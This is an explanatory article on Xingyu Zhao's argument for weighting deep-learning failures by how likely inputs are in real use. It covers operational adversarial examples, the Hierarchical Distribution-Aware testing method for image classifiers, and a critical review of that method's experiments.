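# Xingyu Zhao on testing deep learning by how it will be used: operational adversarial examples and Hierarchical Distribution-Aware testing

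## The case for testing by expected use, up to 2021

Xingyu Zhao is a software reliability researcher at Wuhan University and the University of Warwick. He argues that a deep learning model's failure on an input should count in proportion to how likely that input is in real use. In 2021, he and four colleagues, all then at the University of Liverpool, coined the term "operational adversarial examples" for the failures that matter most by that measure.

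The argument applies an old idea from software engineering to a newer problem in machine learning. Deep learning produces neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many internal values adjusted against example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A classifier is a network that assigns a label to an input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph. During the 2010s researchers showed that a classifier can label a photograph correctly but label it differently after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. They call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

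To make "small" precise, researchers treat an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness, and define a norm ball as all the inputs within a fixed small distance of the original. Distance can be measured in several ways, including the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. A model has adversarial robustness at an image if it gives every input in the ball the same label as the original, which makes robustness a worst-case property that a single exception violates.

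Zhao, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that robustness was "probably *the* property" in the limelight of research on checking neural networks. The methods for checking it were all essentially searches for adversarial examples. A tester takes some input as a test seed, searches the ball of inputs around it, and retrains the model on any adversarial examples found. Zhao objects that this approach usually treats all adversarial examples alike, so an image that no camera will ever produce counts as much as one that a car's camera captures every foggy morning.

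### Weighting failures by use

Reliability engineers already had a way to tell those cases apart. Some inputs come up far more often than others in ordinary operation, and Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, called a specification of the inputs and their relative frequencies an "operational profile". Their testing procedure was to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies, record how long the software runs between failures, and continue until the failure rate is low enough at the required level of confidence. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a systematic way to work out a profile and use it to direct development effort.

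With a profile in hand, the chance of failure becomes a weighted sum. In the notation of Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, slightly simplified, it is

θ = Σ Q(x) × F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Q(x) is the probability that the next input in use is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of getting through N independent uses without a failure is then (1 − θ)^N.

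Suppose two people run the same program, which fails on exactly one kind of request. On average, one makes that request once in 100 uses and the other once in 10,000. Over 100 uses, the first has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and the second about 99%. This is why Zhao treats delivered reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails for its users given how they use it, as a property of the software and its use together.

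Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that probability applies to software failures even though a fixed program that fails on an input once will fail on it every time. Nobody can predict exactly which inputs will arrive or knows which untried inputs would cause a failure (anyone who knew could fix the faults).

The classic evidence that failures are spread very unevenly across faults comes from IBM. In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of whether customers should receive fixes for faults they had not yet met. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) recounts that he analysed the design errors customers had reported from 1975 through 1980, and that about a third concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Such low rates can be estimated by adding up use across many machines, since a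 thousand machines running for five years give 5,000 years of operation. Few fault records permit this calculation, because few include how much the software ran. Adams had usage figures because IBM charged by machine use, according to *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020). *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that customers saw.

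Zhao (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years adds 0.0002 failures a year, so removing 100 such faults cuts the failure rate by 0.02 a year. Removing one fault that appears every five years cuts it by 0.2, ten times as much. The calculation assumes that the rates of separate faults add up. If anything, it overstates the benefit of the 100 fixes. Hatton, citing Adams, reports that about one correction in seven is itself faulty, so 100 corrections might introduce some 14 new defects. If just one of those appeared every five years, it would add ten times as many failures as the 100 corrections removed.

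The sum leaves out harm. A misspelt menu and a crashed aircraft each count as one failure, though somebody responsible for the aircraft may well want to remove even a 5,000-year fault. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they judge a bug's importance only by its contribution to unreliability, and suggest that one could apply the same analysis separately to each class of severity. That seems a fair answer, but somebody has to define the classes before testing starts.

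### Looking for bugs and measuring reliability

In debug testing, testers look for failures so that developers can fix them, and they favour inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. In operational testing, they draw inputs as real use would and use the failures they observe to estimate how often the system will fail. Zhao, who in 2026 calls the second kind acceptance testing, compares the two to driving practice and a driving examination. An instructor makes a learner repeat the hard manoeuvres, while an examiner wants to know how the learner drives in conditions resembling an ordinary road. The examiner could not learn this by counting the learner's failed attempts at parallel parking during lessons.

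Even if frequent failures matter most, operational testing, which draws every test from the profile, finds few bugs once a system is reasonably good. Frankl and colleagues show this first for a program with a single failure region, which they define as a set of failing inputs that one fix removes. Let q be the chance that a random input from the profile lands in the region, and d the chance that a debug test does. After T tests, with a fix whenever a test fails, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^T for operational testing and q(1 − d)^T for debug testing. Debug testing therefore gives a lower expected failure probability whenever d is larger than q. When q is tiny, as in a system that must almost never fail, operational tests will hardly ever hit the region, and debug testing is the only realistic way to improve the system.

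The comparison changes when a program has several failure regions. Frankl and colleagues construct a program with one large region, which users hit once in 100 uses, and five small ones, which they hit once in 1,000 uses each. To reduce the total failure probability from 0.015 to the target of 0.01, the tester has to remove either the large region or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. The debug tester divides the input space into six parts, each containing one region, and runs one test in each part. This tester has good intuition about the small regions but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

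| Method | Chance of finding at least one failure | Chance of reaching the target | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% | 0.0144 |
| Debug testing, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% | 0.0010 |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% | 0.0114 |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% | 0.0124 |

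The debug tester in the last row almost always finds something but reaches the target less often than the operational tester, who usually finds nothing. This is partly because the operational tester gets six tries at the large region and the debug tester gets only one. On average, though, even this debug tester leaves the program slightly more reliable. Frankl and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived" and conclude that neither method is always better.

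Zhao and colleagues cite this work in 2021 for the narrower point that operational testing is inefficient at detecting bugs. In response, they still search for failures, but use the profile to decide where failures would matter and signals from inside the model to decide where they are likely. This is close to the advice in the 1998 analysis, in which Frankl and colleagues recommend that testers with limited resources use only debug methods that concentrate on the most important failure regions.

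A search steered in this way does not by itself estimate reliability, because the tester has chosen failure-prone inputs more often than users would, which makes the raw proportion of failures too high. Zhao's 2026 paper notes that importance sampling can correct for this by weighting the results. If the tester runs an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, each result on it gets a weight of one tenth. The correction works only if the tester knows both frequencies.

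### The 2021 proposal

Zhao and his co-authors, Wei Huang, Sven Schewe, Yi Dong and Xiaowei Huang, made their proposal in April 2021. They define operational adversarial examples as those that "have relatively high chance to be seen in future operation". They give no threshold for "relatively high", so adversarial examples can be ranked by this chance, but the definition doesn't specify which ones count as operational.

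Other researchers had already objected to unrealistic test images. DeepXplore, an earlier tool for testing neural networks, used domain-specific constraints to keep its test cases valid and realistic, and there were measures of how natural a generated test looked. Zhao and colleagues wanted a stricter standard. They write that every operational adversarial example is natural, but many natural ones are not operational. For example, a photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow is natural but irrelevant to a car that will only drive in Singapore. A tester who cares about that car's reliability should spend the effort on heavy rain instead.

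They apply Adams's lesson to neural networks by analogy, without measuring whether adversarial examples differ as widely in frequency as IBM's faults did, though this is plausible. The analogy is also loose when it comes to repair. Frankl and colleagues assume that a fix removes a failure region and adds no new failures, but retraining changes values throughout a network, so it may misclassify inputs that it used to classify correctly.

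The proposed method would draw on three kinds of information:

- **The operational profile.** Zhao and colleagues stress that this need not match the training or test data, and that it may change after deployment.
- **Naturalness.** Ideally the profile would give a probability for every possible image. In practice a tester can hope to estimate it only coarsely, for a "cell" of inputs such as the norm ball around a real photograph. Inside the cell, a score for how natural an image looks stands in for the missing probabilities. The authors call this a fallback.
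- **The gradient of the loss.** The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises that number fastest. Attack algorithms follow it to find misclassified inputs quickly.

These considerations conflict. A tester who followed only the profile and naturalness would be doing operational testing, which finds few bugs, while following only the gradient would mean collecting adversarial examples that users may never encounter. The authors describe the task as finding a good trade-off.

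They arrange the work as a loop of five steps. First, the tester learns the operational profile and synthesises a dataset that reflects it. They expect simulation and data augmentation (making new examples by altering existing ones) to help with the synthesis. The new dataset is needed because developers normally balance training data across categories, whereas use is rarely balanced. The tester then samples seeds from this dataset, giving more weight to those that look likely to be near failures. For this step they cite earlier work by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, who used auxiliary information about which data points are likely to cause failure.

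The tester next searches around each seed for adversarial examples. Existing attack algorithms do this efficiently, and the new method would add a constraint that keeps the search among natural-looking inputs. The tester then retrains the model on the examples found, ideally accounting for how likely each failure is, which existing methods of adversarial training did not do. Finally, the tester assesses the delivered reliability of the retrained model. Zhao and his colleagues had a preliminary model for this assessment from a separate project. If reliability is still too low, the tester uses the assessment to adjust the sampling and the search, then repeats every step after learning the profile.

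The proposal covers only natural perturbations, not those made by attackers. A footnote explains that altered inputs can come from either source, but that attackers' behaviour is hard to model and predict with a probability distribution over inputs. The restriction follows from the formula. An attacker can deliberately submit an input that has a low probability under the profile because ordinary users would almost never produce it, so a model that did well by this method could still be easy to attack.

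Zhao and colleagues published this plan in the "fast abstract" track of the 2021 International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks. The paper has no experiments, implementation or detailed algorithm. It presents each of the five steps as a research question with some suggestions for answering it, and they concede that building the pieces and joining them up would be challenging.

They wanted the finished method judged by whether it needs significantly fewer test cases than state-of-the-art methods to reach the same level of reliability. This standard is demanding because a tester could find many operational adversarial examples and still not meet it. The tester would also have to repair the model, measure its delivered reliability, and do the same for a rival method until the two reached the same level. The comparison therefore depends as much on the assessment, the last step of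 the loop, as on the search.

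## How Hierarchical Distribution-Aware testing works, 2022–2023

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) turned part of the 2021 plan into working software. Wei Huang and Zhao wrote the paper with Xiaowei Huang and with Alec Banks and Victoria Cox of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their method, Hierarchical Distribution-Aware (HDA) testing, covers the five-step loop up to finding the adversarial examples. It leaves retraining to existing techniques and reliability assessment to later work.

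### Splitting the distribution in two

To favour likely failures, a tester has to know how likely each image is, and nobody can estimate this directly. The experiments use SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Even if a tester recorded only whether each value was high or low, there would be 2^3072 possible images, a number with 925 digits. Any real set of photographs is far too small to show which of these are common.

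Huang and colleagues therefore work at two levels. The global distribution gives the likelihood of each combination of features, such as a thick, slanted 7 on a dark background. The local distribution covers the images that share those features and differ only in fine pixel detail. In their notation,

p(x) = ∫ p_l(x | x ∈ η_z) × p_g(x ∈ η_z) dz

where z is a combination of features and η_z is the region of images that share it. The global term p_g is the probability that the next image falls in the region, and the local term p_l is the likelihood of one particular image given that it does. In practice the region is a norm ball around a real photograph. This is a compromise, because such balls cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

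The same split gives a measure of robustness. For a region η with correct label y, the local robustness R_l(η, y) is the probability that the model answers y on an image drawn from the local distribution. This is a form of probabilistic robustness, so one failing image in the ball lowers the score only slightly. Global robustness weights each region by its probability:

R_g = Σ p_g(x ∈ η) × R_l(η, y)

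Suppose 90% of images fall in a region where local robustness is 0.99, and 10% in a region where it is 0.5. Global robustness is then 0.941, while an unweighted average would be 0.745.

If both distributions matched real use and the regions covered every input, 1 − R_g would equal θ, the chance of failure per use in the reliability formula. This depends on judging the model against the correct label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines a similar measure, "total statistical robustness", which compares the model's answer on each altered image with its answer on the original. By that definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer for a photograph and all its altered versions counts as perfectly robust around that photograph.

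Calculating R_g takes a lot of computation because it requires the local robustness of many regions. The experiments instead use an empirical version, which is the model's weighted accuracy on adversarial examples that a chosen method finds around a validation set.

### Stage 1: estimating which features are common

The tester first compresses the images with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in 2013, and in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) they describe it as a way to train the two networks together.

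Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original, so the encoder has to keep what matters most to the image's overall appearance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the encoder's output is from a simple bell-curve distribution. Minimising it makes the encoder less likely to scatter its codes arbitrarily, and similar images tend to end up close together.

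For each image, the encoder produces a bell curve in the latent space, the space of possible lists, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in each dimension. Huang and colleagues use four dimensions for the house numbers and 32 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 12,288 numbers per image.

Kernel density estimation then shows how crowded each part of the latent space is. It works like a smoothed histogram. The tester places a small hill over each of the n compressed training images and averages the heights of all the hills at any point z:

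Pr(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ K_{h_i}(z − μ_i)

K is the shape of each hill, here a bell curve, and h_i is its width. Where many images have similar codes, the hills overlap and the estimate is high. Very narrow hills would leave a separate spike over every training image, and very wide ones would blur distinct groups together. An analyst normally has to choose the width, but the encoder already gives a standard deviation σ_i for each image, so the authors set h_i = σ_i.

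They then treat the probability of a region as proportional to the density at its centre, which assumes that all regions are the same size in the latent space. Kernel density estimation works poorly in high dimensions, so the images have to be compressed first. But compression discards fine pixel detail, including the small perturbations that produce adversarial examples. A tester can therefore use the latent space to find a promising photograph but not the altered versions of it, so the method also needs a local level.

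The estimate is built from training images, so it shows what is common in the training data, whereas Zhao's argument concerns what is common in use. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2021 that the two may differ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they substitute one for the other. They claim a higher operational impact only on the assumption that the training data represent future inputs, and they plan to account for distribution shifts in later versions.

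If a developer trains a sign classifier on equal numbers of stop signs and speed limit signs, but drivers see ten speed limit signs for every stop sign, the estimate gives stop signs ten times too much weight relative to speed limit signs. The problem is worse for inputs missing from the training data. Their estimated density is close to zero, so they rank near the bottom no matter how badly the model handles them. *DistXplore* (2023), a paper on a rival testing method, raises this objection to distribution-aware testing in general.

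The repair looks simple in principle if the tester has a log of images from real use. Neither the autoencoder nor the density estimate needs labels, so the tester could fit both to the log and leave the later stages unchanged. A system that nobody has used yet has no such log.

### Stage 2: choosing where to search

The tester needs seeds that lie in likely regions and have failures nearby. Measuring each candidate's local robustness means sampling altered images and counting the failures, which would use up the budget the tester is trying to save. Huang and colleagues call this a paradox. They instead predict how fragile a seed is from information about the seed alone, using either of two indicators.

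One indicator uses the gradient of the prediction loss, which they define as

J(f(x′), y) = max over i ≠ y of [f_i(x′) − f_y(x′)]

Here f_i(x′) is the probability that the model gives to label i. The loss is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the right one. If a model gives a handwritten 7 a probability of 0.7 for "7" and 0.2 for "1", with the rest spread over other digits, the loss is −0.5. It reaches zero when a wrong label draws level, and a positive loss means a misclassification. The indicator is

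S_grad = ‖∇ₓ J(f(x), y)‖∞

or the steepest rate at which a change to any single pixel value moves the loss. A large value suggests that a small perturbation could tip the model over. Calculating it requires access to the inside of the model.

The other indicator needs only the model's outputs:

S_sep = min over x̂ with a different label of ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖∞

The tester calculates the separation by comparing the model's list of outputs for the seed with its list for every image with a different label, and keeping the smallest distance. If the model responds to a 7 almost as it responds to some 1, a slight change may be enough to make it confuse them. A small separation therefore means high fragility, so the tester has to invert the score before using it, for example by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting it from 1. Huang and colleagues leave this inversion implicit.

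For every image in a test set, the tester looks up the global density, calculates one of the indicators, puts both on the same scale and multiplies them. The k images with the highest products become the seeds, where k depends on the budget. Three invented images show the effect:

| Image | Density | Predicted fragility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Slightly smudged 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
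| 7 in a very unusual style | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The product ranks the smudged 7 first. The unusual 7 would come first if the tester cared only about finding failures, and the ordinary 7 would if the tester followed only the distribution.

Multiplying the two follows from the way of measuring reliability in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), an earlier paper by Zhao and others, which weights local robustness by the probability of each region in use. If the weights add up to 1, the shortfall in global robustness is

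1 − R_g = Σ p_g × (1 − R_l)

and each region's share of it is its probability times its chance of failure. The ranking approximates that share. The approximation is rough, since an indicator can correlate well with local robustness without being proportional to the chance of failure. In the authors' own measurements that chance differs between balls by many orders of magnitude, which a score between 0 and 1 can hardly reflect.

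Taking the top k seeds also differs from the 2021 plan, in which the tester would have sampled seeds at random with unequal weights. Under a strict ranking, a tester with a small budget could select very similar images from the densest part of the latent space, because no step in the selection favors variety.

Once the tester has the seeds, the method divides the test cases among them in proportion to density alone. A tester who kept the ordinary and the smudged 7 and could run 1,400 test cases would use 900 for the ordinary one and 500 for the smudged one.

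### Stage 3: searching around a seed

The search must stay close to the seed, because a large enough change can turn a 7 into a 1, and a model that then answers "1" is right. Huang and colleagues set the limit using r-separation, which a collection of images has if any two with different correct labels are at least 2r apart. An altered image within r of the seed is then at least as close to the seed as to any image of another class, so it should keep the seed's label.

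Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in four collections, using the L∞ norm. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). For the house numbers, the distance was 0.094 after they excluded three of the 73,257 images because of conflicting labels or heavy noise.

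The largest r the data allow is half of each distance, or about 0.37, 0.11 and 0.05. The HDA experiments use radii of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.03, which are within those limits and close to the radii usually used in adversarial attack research. Yang and colleagues point out that standard datasets are "quite clean" and contain few ambiguous images, so the guarantee may be weaker for images from a camera in everyday use.

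Within the ball, the tester runs a genetic algorithm, a search that improves a population of candidates by repeatedly selecting and mixing the better ones. It needs only the model's outputs. The steps are:

1. Make N copies of the seed and add random noise of up to r to every pixel value.
2. Score each candidate with a fitness function, and draw parents at random with better odds for higher scores.
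3. Create children by swapping a random half of the pixel values between two parents.
4. Alter some of the children's pixel values at random without leaving the ball.
5. Combine parents and children into the next population and return to step 2, until the best score stops improving or the rounds run out.

With the authors' settings of 1,000 candidates and at most 500 rounds, a search can involve around half a million candidate images per seed.

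What distinguishes HDA's version is that it has two fitness functions:

F₁ = J(f(x′), y)

F₂ = J(f(x′), y) + α × L(x, x′)

L measures image quality, meaning how closely the altered image resembles the seed, and α sets how much quality counts. The authors try three measures. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixel values, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks images in the same order. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

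In each round, the algorithm selects parents by F₁ if the model classifies most candidates correctly, and by F₂ if most are adversarial examples.

The switch is necessary because the unaltered seed has the best possible quality, and the model gets it right. For example, a near-copy of the seed might have a loss of −0.3 and a quality of 0.95, while an adversarial example has a loss of 0.1 and a quality of 0.5. With α = 1, F₂ is 0.65 for the near-copy and 0.60 for the adversarial example. An algorithm that used only F₂ would tend to breed from the near-copy, and the adversarial examples could disappear over many rounds. Under F₁, the adversarial example scores higher. Lowering α to 0.5 would also reverse the order under F₂, but it would make the perturbations more visible.

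Huang and colleagues considered NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that finds the range of trade-offs between two goals. They rejected it because much of its search would go to images that look good but are classified correctly by the model. Their own algorithm can also return such images, because it selects the m candidates with the highest F₂, and a near-copy can score higher than an adversarial example. The tester still has to check which of the returned images are failures.

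### Image quality in place of likelihood

The method uses L in place of p_l, the likelihood of an altered image within its ball. Huang and colleagues define the local distribution as one that captures "perceptual quality", and they acknowledge that their three scores are only indicators of it. Even a perfect measure of perceptual quality would show how similar an image looks to the seed, not how often a camera produces it.

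The substitution works best for simple camera noise. If every pixel value varies independently along the same bell curve, an image with a smaller squared error is more likely than one with a larger error. But far more possible images are moderately noisy than almost clean. With 3,072 values, nearly every noisy copy would have a mean squared error within about 10% of the same figure. The camera would therefore almost never produce a near-perfect copy, even though such a copy would be the most likely single image.

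Other disturbances fit less well. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Zhao, note that noise may increase in the darker parts of an image, that motion blur may depend on an object's speed, and that the true distribution of perturbations is rarely known in practice. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich built their tests around common disturbances, which they explicitly distinguished from worst-case ones.

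Fog can easily change a pixel's brightness by more than 0.03. The foggy image is then outside the ball, and HDA cannot reach it with any value of α. HDA can account for fog or heavy rain only if the candidate seeds already include photographs taken in such weather.

The search produces its images through many rounds of selection, and random noise would hardly ever reproduce one exactly. Finding one proves that the ball contains failures but doesn't show what share of the ball fails, which is what local robustness measures. Preferring the least visible change also suits an attacker who wants to escape notice, and the 2021 proposal had left attackers out.

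## What the experiments on the method found

Huang and colleagues tried HDA on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, CelebA portraits and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. They used a different network architecture for each dataset, from LeNet5, an early design for reading digits, to MobileNetV1, a compact design for phones. They trained ten models per dataset from different random starting values. The models' average accuracy on test images ranged from 88% on CIFAR-10 to 99% on MNIST. These results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from small classifiers, with images no more than 64 pixels wide, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

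The rival methods were:

- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)**, a standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss inside the norm ball, here for ten short steps.
- **FGSM**, an older attack that takes a single step along the gradient.
- **AutoAttack**, which combines several attacks.
- **Coverage-guided testing**, which adds random noise to images and tries to activate as many of the network's internal units as possible, much as a software tester tries to run every line of a program.
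- **Outlier filtering**, a distribution-aware method that uses an autoencoder to rule out altered images too unlike the training data.
- **Feature-space search**, a distribution-aware method that picks random points in the latent space and decodes them into images.

### Checking the parts

Huang and colleagues first checked each stage of HDA separately. Images drawn from their density estimate resembled the training data far more than images drawn evenly from the whole latent space, though that is an easy baseline to beat. They also clustered the compressed images and measured how well the clusters matched the true labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.565 for MNIST but only 0.015 for SVHN, the house-number dataset. A density estimate can be useful without separating the digits, but the "common features" in SVHN are probably colours and backgrounds more than digits.

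The fragility indicators correlated reasonably well with measured local robustness, at between 0.56 and 0.79 on a logarithmic scale over 1,000 random test images per collection. As the weight on image quality increased, a genetic algorithm with a single fitness function lost all its adversarial examples, while the method's algorithm, which uses two, kept about 60% of its population adversarial.

### Seeds

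On MNIST, the seeds that HDA chose had an average density of 0.0293, compared with 0.0034 for random seeds. HDA's seeds were almost certain to have a higher average, because it ranks images partly by density. Local robustness is a better test, because HDA only predicts it. If the paper's logarithms are natural, random perturbations fooled the model about 29% of the time around a typical HDA seed from Fashion-MNIST, and about 3 times in 10 million around a typical random seed.

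The MNIST figures are more awkward for a method meant to find likely failures. HDA did find spots where the model was weaker, but around a typical HDA seed, a random perturbation fooled the model only about once in 4 billion tries. The paper averages logarithms, so a few seeds could be much more fragile than this.

Huang and colleagues also tried DSA and DeepGini, two existing methods for picking images that a model is likely to misclassify. Both chose seeds with lower density than random selection did. The researchers say this is because images that confuse a model tend to be unusual.

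### Searching around the seeds

To separate the effect of seed choice from that of the search method, the authors ran PGD, coverage-guided testing and HDA's genetic algorithm on both random seeds and HDA's seeds. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a trained network extracts from the original and altered images. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike.

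| Search method | Seeds | MNIST: seeds with a failure | CIFAR-10: seeds with a failure | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Random | 42.2% | 100% | 96.1 | 9 |
| PGD | HDA | 78.5% | 100% | 98.6 | 10 |
| Coverage-guided | Random | 0.02% | 15.0% | 87.9 | 6,678 |
| Coverage-guided | HDA | 3.0% | 44.9% | 90.5 | 1,823 |
| HDA | Random | 20.8% | 100% | 62.6 | 352 |
| HDA | HDA | 67.6% | 100% | 65.8 | 709 |

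Given the same seeds, HDA's search finds no more failures than PGD. On CIFAR-10, both find one from every seed, but HDA takes about 70 times as long. On MNIST, HDA finds fewer. However, HDA needs only the model's outputs, whereas PGD needs access to the model's internals. HDA's images also stay closer to the originals.

HDA's seeds also help competing methods. They nearly double PGD's success on MNIST and triple that of coverage-guided testing on CIFAR-10. A tester who has access to the model and doesn't mind more visible changes could therefore run PGD on HDA's seeds and finish in seconds.

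It is harder to judge how much the closer images matter. HDA's search minimises squared pixel error, so it should score well on another measure of closeness. HDA's advantage also varies. On the house numbers, the FID was 91.1 for HDA, 94.0 for coverage-guided testing and 103.3 for PGD, all on HDA's seeds. Huang and colleagues note that judging perceptual quality typically involves human observers, but they report no trial with human observers.

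### The other distribution-aware methods

On MNIST, HDA changed pixels by an average distance of 0.076, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. This was within the permitted radius of 0.1. Outlier filtering averaged 0.917 and feature-space search 0.558.

Changes this large can alter what the picture shows. Both averages are well beyond 0.37, the limit within which an altered MNIST image is sure to stay nearest to its own class. In one example, feature-space search turned a 7 into what looks like a 1, so a tester could record a failure where the model had answered correctly.

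*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) reports a similar problem with SinVAD, another tool that searches a latent space. SinVAD reached a defect detection rate of 100% while producing invalid images, some of them plain black.

A large pixel change doesn't prove that the label has changed. For example, making a 7 much paler changes many pixels by a large amount, but the digit is still a 7. The comparison shows that HDA stays within its built-in limit, which neither rival has.

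### Models trained to resist attacks

Huang and colleagues also tested models adversarially trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, HDA found failures from 86.5% of its seeds, PGD from 45.5% and AutoAttack from 41.9%. On MNIST the figures were 36.8%, 1.4% and 4.9%. They conclude that adversarial training affects HDA less than it affects the attacks.

But the attacks almost certainly started from random seeds. Their seeds on CIFAR-10 had an average density of 0.0028, close to the 0.0033 for random seeds and about a ninth of the 0.0261 for HDA's. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, PGD's results on the normally trained models are also identical to its random-seed results from the earlier experiment.

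The choice of seeds alone can reverse the ranking. On normally trained MNIST models, HDA scores 67.6%, while PGD scores 42.2% from random seeds and 78.5% from HDA's seeds. The paper doesn't report a run of PGD from HDA's seeds on adversarially trained models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 86.5% and 45.5% comes from HDA's search. PGD was also at a disadvantage because those models had been trained against it specifically, although this is unlikely to explain AutoAttack's low score.

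The paper lists identical results for PGD and FGSM on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, including the same FID to three decimal places. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### Retraining

The retraining experiment comes closest to a developer's goal in testing, which is a better model, but it covers only MNIST and SVHN. The authors drew 10,000 seeds from the global distribution and used each method to search for adversarial examples around them. They then trained the normal models for ten more rounds on the original training data plus 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of the examples found.

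They scored the results on a new set of adversarial examples, one for each of the same 10,000 seeds. The original models misclassified all of these by construction, so their global robustness on this test was zero.

| Method | MNIST, 500 examples: robustness | MNIST, 500 examples: test accuracy | SVHN, 50,000 examples: robustness | SVHN, 50,000 examples: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0% | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% |
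| HDA | 89.7% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 80.6% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 97.6% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 98.9% | 56.6% | 76.4% |
| Outlier filtering | 40.2% | 98.1% | 18.2% | 72.2% |
| Feature-space search | 37.7% | 97.9% | 24.0% | 78.2% |

HDA scores much higher on robustness than the other methods. On MNIST, HDA with 500 examples reaches about the same robustness as PGD with 50,000 (90.5%). If this robustness score can stand in for reliability, HDA meets the 2021 standard of needing significantly fewer test cases.

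The comparison of retrained models probably favours HDA. Huang and colleagues chose the scoring examples "according to local distribution", meaning by image quality, and HDA also optimises image quality when it searches. A model retrained on HDA's examples is therefore scored on images much like those it was retrained on, while the other methods' models were retrained on different kinds of images. Retraining and scoring also used the same seeds, which makes the overlap closer.

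The result is still informative despite the overlap. The experiment used 1,000 seeds to produce 5,000 examples, and if the ratio was the same for MNIST, its 500 examples came from only 100 seeds. A model that scores 89.7% across 10,000 seeds has probably learned more than those 100 neighbourhoods, unless a few seeds account for most of the weight in the score. But a fairer comparison would have used fresh seeds and scored every model on several kinds of altered image, including those made by PGD and those with ordinary camera noise.

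### Does the retrained model fail less often?

On the house-number images, retraining on 50,000 HDA examples cut test accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%. If the test images represent use, the model went from failing on about one ordinary image in 20 to about one in five, which in Zhao's own terms is a large loss of delivered reliability. Retraining on PGD examples cut accuracy further, to 63.8%, but a developer could also choose not to retrain and keep the original 94.9%.

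Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often users would meet the kind of altered image that the model has learned to handle. Suppose a share w of inputs in use resemble the scoring examples and the rest resemble the test images. The original model fails on all of the first kind and 5.1% of the second. The retrained model fails on 8.7% and 19.4%. It fails less often overall only if

w > 14.3 / (14.3 + 91.3) ≈ 13.5%

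where 14.3 is the loss in test accuracy and 91.3 the gain in robustness, both in percentage points. With 500 HDA examples the loss is one point and the gain 51.2, so the threshold falls to 1.9%. On MNIST with 500 examples it is only 0.2%.

So light retraining might well be worthwhile, but heavy retraining on SVHN almost certainly wouldn't be. Nobody has measured w, but the paper's robustness estimates suggest that it is small for random noise. Around a typical HDA seed from SVHN, about one random perturbation in 4,000 fools the model, even though HDA picked those seeds for their fragility. Real disturbances may be more harmful than random noise, which would favour retraining. An attacker could make w as high as they liked, which would favour retraining even more, but that concerns adversarial robustness.

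Huang and colleagues never calculate a probability of failure in use, before or after retraining. Methods for estimating such figures exist. *DeepSample* (2024), for example, studies ways of sampling tests to assess a network's accuracy in operation. The HDA paper's evidence supports its claim of growth in robustness, with the reservations above about scoring.

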